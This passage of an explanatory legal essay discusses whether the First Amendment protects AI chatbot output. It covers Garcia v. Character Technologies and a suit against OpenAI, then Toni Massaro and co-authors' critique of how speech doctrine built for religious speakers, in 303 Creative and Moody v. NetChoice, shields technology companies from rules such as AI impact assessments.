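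- **The AI itself.** The Constitution gives speech rights only to human beings under American jurisdiction, so an AI has none for now. This part is aimed at Massaro and Norton.
- **The company that owns it.** A corporation's rights derive from those of the people in it. If none of them is speaking, the corporation has no speech to protect.

Each step is open to dispute. Barthold's point about training data and limits is a reply to the first step, because a developer who trains a chatbot to avoid a topic or favor a tone has made choices about expression. Salib's point about jurisdiction is stronger, but Massaro and Norton had based most of their case on listeners, who do have rights.

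Salib accepts that listeners have a First Amendment interest in AI output. He argues that laws burdening listening burden protected speech only indirectly, so courts should apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. The disagreement is therefore narrower than his title suggests. On either view, a ban on chatbots criticizing the president would probably fail, and a narrow ban on instructions for making nerve gas would probably survive. The difference would matter most for broad safety rules that block much harmless output to stop the dangerous part.

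Courts upheld the ban on foreign campaign spending despite the logic of *Citizens United*, which is a reason for caution in predicting how they would rule on AI speech. They could make a similar exception for machines, even if First Amendment doctrine contains few barriers to protecting what machines say.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida took up part of the question in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbots, and Google after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbots' output was protected speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, Reuters).

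Judge Anne Conway accepted one necessary step in the companies' argument. She wrote that courts regularly recognize listeners' rights, and she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert her customers' rights. In a footnote to her order, she added that a chatbot is not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights does not protect it.

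She then asked whether there was any speech for the users to receive. The companies had compared their chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but she found they had not explained the resemblance. She wrote that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are ...". At that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, and she let most of the case go ahead.

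Conway turned for guidance to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett had wondered whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like such a model's decisions than like a rule written by people.

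The order only partly supports Massaro and Norton. Conway took listeners' rights seriously, but the question she borrowed from Barrett is about whether there is a human being behind the words, which is closer to Salib's approach. Her First Amendment analysis relies on court decisions and cites no scholarship on AI speech. The order is an early ruling by one trial judge and does not bind other courts.

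FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It also explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, highlighted the words "at this stage", which the companies' lawyers could read as an invitation to try again later in the case.

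They never had to, because the parties settled out of court. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance. Conway's order may influence later cases in another way. It let Garcia pursue product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas the chatbots expressed. Lawyers who base their complaints on design may be able to avoid much of the argument about speech.

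Another Florida case now raises the issue. A widow sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In September 2026, the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

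## What has Massaro said about regulating technology companies since then?

In their articles on AI speech, Massaro and her co-authors argued that government may sometimes regulate speech to protect listeners. In her later work, she considers whether courts will allow such regulation. The speakers she worries about are mostly technology companies, which use the First Amendment to challenge laws on privacy, children's safety and content moderation.

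### Changing free speech law a little at a time

Norton and Massaro (2021), in *Free Speech and Democracy*, argued that the Supreme Court's doctrine rests on an outdated picture of how speech works. Speech is now abundant and easy to produce, and both governments and powerful companies can use it to suppress other people's speech. An official can silence a critic without arresting her, for example, by using thousands of fake accounts to bury what she writes.

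They divided reforms into "topples", which would replace existing doctrine, and "tweaks", which would adjust it, and they concentrated on tweaks. Edward Rubin, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in March 2021, attributes this choice to the incremental way judges reason and to widespread reverence for the protections Americans already have. He describes three of their proposals:

- Courts would give more weight to listeners. A patient's need for truthful information, for example, would count for more against a doctor's wish not to provide it.
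- Courts would be less strict about neutrality. Government could regulate some messages because of their content if the aim was to prevent deception, as with bots that pose as individuals.
- Courts would reconsider the rule that the First Amendment binds only government, and might then require some internet companies to be more inclusive.

Norton and Massaro accepted that government control of speech is dangerous and that the current rule gives private parties valuable autonomy. Rubin thought they undersold their ideas, which he believed pointed toward a new understanding of how speech works. The third proposal supports his view, because a court order forcing a private company to restore a deleted post would be a large change, even if its supporters called it small.

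Massaro also reviewed Petersen's *How Machines Came to Speak*, which examines court cases on phonographs, radio, film and computer code. Petersen found that the legal category of speech had grown from oratory and print to include expressive acts, algorithms and data. Her publisher quotes Massaro's review in *Law, Culture and the Humanities*, which called the book "a compelling contribution to this much-needed reexamination". The growth of the category matters for regulation because companies can challenge more laws when more activities count as speech.

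### A wedding website and a news feed

Massaro's fullest treatment of technology companies is *From Gods to Google* (2025), a *Yale Law Journal* article she wrote with Rebecca Aviel, Margot Kaminski and Andrew Keane Woods. They argue that the Supreme Court, by protecting religious speakers, created rights that technology companies can also claim. They base the argument on two recent cases.

Lorie Smith, a Christian website designer in Colorado, planned to start making wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples. Colorado bars businesses open to the public from discriminating by sexual orientation, so she asked the courts to exempt her. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled for her. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her websites would be "pure speech", which the state could not compel. He relied on *Barnette*, the case of the schoolchildren who refused to salute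 the flag.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to stop what their supporters saw as the silencing of conservatives on social media. Florida barred platforms from banning political candidates and "journalistic enterprises". Texas barred platforms with more than fifty million active users from blocking or removing posts because of the views in them. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the laws. Its lawyer, Paul Clement, told the justices that the principles of *303 Creative* applied fully to the internet. On that view, Texas could not make Facebook carry a post, just as Colorado could not make Smith design a website.

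All nine justices sent the cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered before judging them as a whole. In an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, five justices also said that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to their main feeds, and that Texas could not override those choices to change the balance of views. Kagan suggested that delivering private messages might be different, and she did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do.

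Kagan also wrote, in a passage quoted in *First Amendment Governance*, that citizens need "access to information from many sources". Norton and Massaro had a similar aim in 2021, but Kagan's ruling makes their proposal to require internet companies to be more inclusive much harder to carry out. The Court barely mentioned *303 Creative*, so lower courts had to work out how to reconcile the two decisions.

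### From believers to companies

Aviel and colleagues trace the problem to cases before *303 Creative*. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a church challenged limits on signs for its services, and the Court widened the class of laws that count as content-based. In 2024 a federal judge in Utah relied on *Reed* to rule against a law on children's use of social media, because the law singled out social media companies. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court sided with faith-based pregnancy centers that California had ordered to post notices, including one about low-cost abortion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, relied on that decision in 2024 to rule against a law that made social media companies report on how they moderate posts.

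The authors call the pattern the "oppressed-speaker paradigm". The Court imagines a persecuted believer facing a domineering government, a vivid example of the distrust behind negative theories of free speech. This picture fits the children in *Barnette* but poorly describes a large technology company, which has no conscience and often has more power than the users a law is meant to protect.

Aviel and colleagues argue that the Court cannot deny technology companies these rights, which it developed for believers, without breaking its own rule against favoring some speakers. They quote that rule from *Citizens United*, the decision Massaro had applied to foreigners in 2011. A separate clause of the First Amendment, the Free Exercise Clause, gives religion special consideration, but free speech law has to be neutral. A statement about what God requires expresses a viewpoint, and government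 may not prefer it to an atheist's.

This argument about logic is stronger than the authors' argument about motive, because a company's lawyer can cite a ruling whatever the justices' motives were. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which the authors also discuss, the Court protected companies that used records of doctors' prescriptions to market drugs, and no religious speaker was involved. The authors accept that hostility to business regulation explains part of the trend. It is hard to tell from judicial opinions how much of the rest comes from sympathy for religion.

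### Five criticisms of *303 Creative*

Aviel and colleagues object to five steps in the Court's reasoning, each of which could help a technology company:

1. The Court used the Free Speech Clause when it could have used the Free Exercise Clause. A free exercise claim needs a religious belief behind it, and a successful one usually brings an exemption from a law that stays in force. Google has no religion, but it can bring a free speech claim.
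2. It treated web design as "pure speech", although Colorado was regulating a refusal to serve customers. When a law aimed at conduct affects speech only incidentally, courts normally apply intermediate scrutiny. Nearly every digital product contains words, images or symbols, so nearly any rule about one could look like a rule about speech.
3. It treated the websites as Smith's speech and overlooked the couples who would pay for them. Wedding guests would assume that the couple was speaking. Online, the same mistake would favor Facebook over a user whose post it wants to remove.
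4. It assumed that the law burdened Smith heavily and never measured the burden. She could have left her name off the websites. Colorado's lawyer even agreed that a designer could state her opposition to same-sex marriage on her websites, provided she put it on all of them. A company could likewise present a short factual notice as a serious intrusion.
5. It did not apply strict scrutiny, so Colorado had no chance to show that its reason was compelling and its law narrow. If courts did the same in technology cases, a state could lose before anyone considered the harm it wanted to prevent.

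The third criticism is the most open to dispute. Smith said she would tell each couple's story in her own words, with original artwork, and Colorado had agreed that her designs were expressive. The authors concede that courts often protect companies that carry other people's messages, such as broadcasters and billboard owners, even when nobody thinks the message is the company's own.

Courts could also use those facts to limit the ruling, because a platform that hosts strangers' posts differs from a designer who writes the text herself. The law professor David Cole has proposed another limit, that the ruling protect only businesses that refuse a message to every customer. Either reading would give technology companies less protection than the authors fear, but one appeals court has already cited *303 Creative* in a case about paperwork.

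### Risk assessments for children and for AI

Under California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, online services that children are likely to use must assess how their products could harm children and report the results to the state attorney general. NetChoice sued and cited *303 Creative* in its brief. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the reporting requirement.

The court held that the state compels speech when it makes a company "opine on potential harm to children". California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the Supreme Court had already applied the First Amendment to disclosures that only the government would see, in a 2021 case about charities' donor lists. The Ninth Circuit therefore applied strict scrutiny. It accepted the state's interest in protecting children, but found that the law's wording was too general to help companies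 identify which designs were harmful.

Aviel and colleagues call the finding of compelled speech "dangerous, even bizarre". By similar logic, they write, the government might violate the First Amendment by making people fill out tax forms or companies describe risks to investors.

The ruling matters for AI because impact assessments are central to the European Union's AI Act and to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The engineers who understand an AI system best usually work for the company that built it. Lawmakers therefore tell the company to look for and reduce risks such as bias or invasions of privacy, usually with light supervision. They write these duties broadly so that the law will still work when the technology changes, but under *Bonta* that breadth can make the law invalid.

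A state might require the maker of hiring software to assess whether the software treats applicants unfairly and to send the result to the attorney general. The company could argue that the state was compelling it to give an opinion, and that a law using a word as broad as "unfairly" cannot pass strict scrutiny.

The state would have a good reply, because the Ninth Circuit said its ruling did not necessarily extend to other impact assessments and contrasted California's requirement with duties to report plain facts. The court also objected that companies had to measure the risk of exposing children to disfavored speech. A hiring program harms people by rejecting them, which has little to do with exposure to ideas. The state could strengthen its case by asking only for figures, such as the share of women the program recommends, but it would then miss any harm that nobody had thought to measure.

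A requirement to assess what a chatbot might say to a twelve-year-old would be more likely to be struck down, because companies would have to predict the harm that words could do to a child, which is close to what the Ninth Circuit rejected.

### The remedy and its critics

Aviel and colleagues do not endorse any particular technology law. They want courts to separate what a product does from what it communicates, and a platform's interests from its users'. They also want judges to measure a law's burden on a speaker and weigh it against the government's reasons. They think *Moody* improved on *303 Creative* in these respects. Kagan indicated that a more lenient test should apply when a state makes platforms explain their decisions about posts, but later in 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to required disclosures in two cases.

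In an account of the article published by University of Arizona Law (2024), Massaro said that protection for individual religious dissidents had "morphed into free speech protection for technology giants". She said it was "time for the Court to take a more nuanced approach."

A test that depends on context gives judges more discretion, a drawback Massaro had recognized in other areas of law. In 1996 she warned gay plaintiffs that an unsympathetic judge could turn loose doctrine against them. Such a test would also make it harder for a small website to predict whether a disclosure law is valid.

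Corbin Barthold of the advocacy group TechFreedom argues that the First Amendment already protects AI output. If he is right, it will be hard to separate a chatbot's conduct from its speech, because most of what it produces is text. Massaro could accept much of his premise, but they would disagree about how far it allows rules that protect listeners.

The Becket Fund for Religious Liberty, a group that litigates for religious freedom, proposed a different limit in a *Moody* brief that supported neither side. According to Aviel and colleagues, the group noted how heavily NetChoice relied on cases about religious speakers and asked the Court to give special protection to those speakers only. That would immediately deprive technology companies of those precedents, but Aviel and colleagues reject the proposal because free speech law would then favor religious viewpoints. They are more open to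 the brief's closing suggestion that courts distinguish claims of conscience from claims of commerce, as long as secular conscience counts too. That distinction would be hard to draw in a case like Smith's, since she was following her conscience and running a business at the same time.

The authors suspect that some justices already lean toward Becket's position. Gorsuch, Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas sided with Smith without asking whether anyone would attribute the websites to her. In *Moody*, the same three thought it mattered whether people attribute users' posts to a platform. The change may reflect religion, but it may also reflect the difference between writing a text and hosting one.

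Massaro and her co-authors would prefer that courts return to deciding cases like Smith's under the Free Exercise Clause, so that a court could excuse a believer and leave the law in force for everyone else. The Court would then have to decide how far that clause protects people whose moral convictions do not depend on belief in a god, such as an atheist designer with an objection as firm as Smith's. In a footnote, Massaro and her co-authors said that she and Aviel were working on that question.
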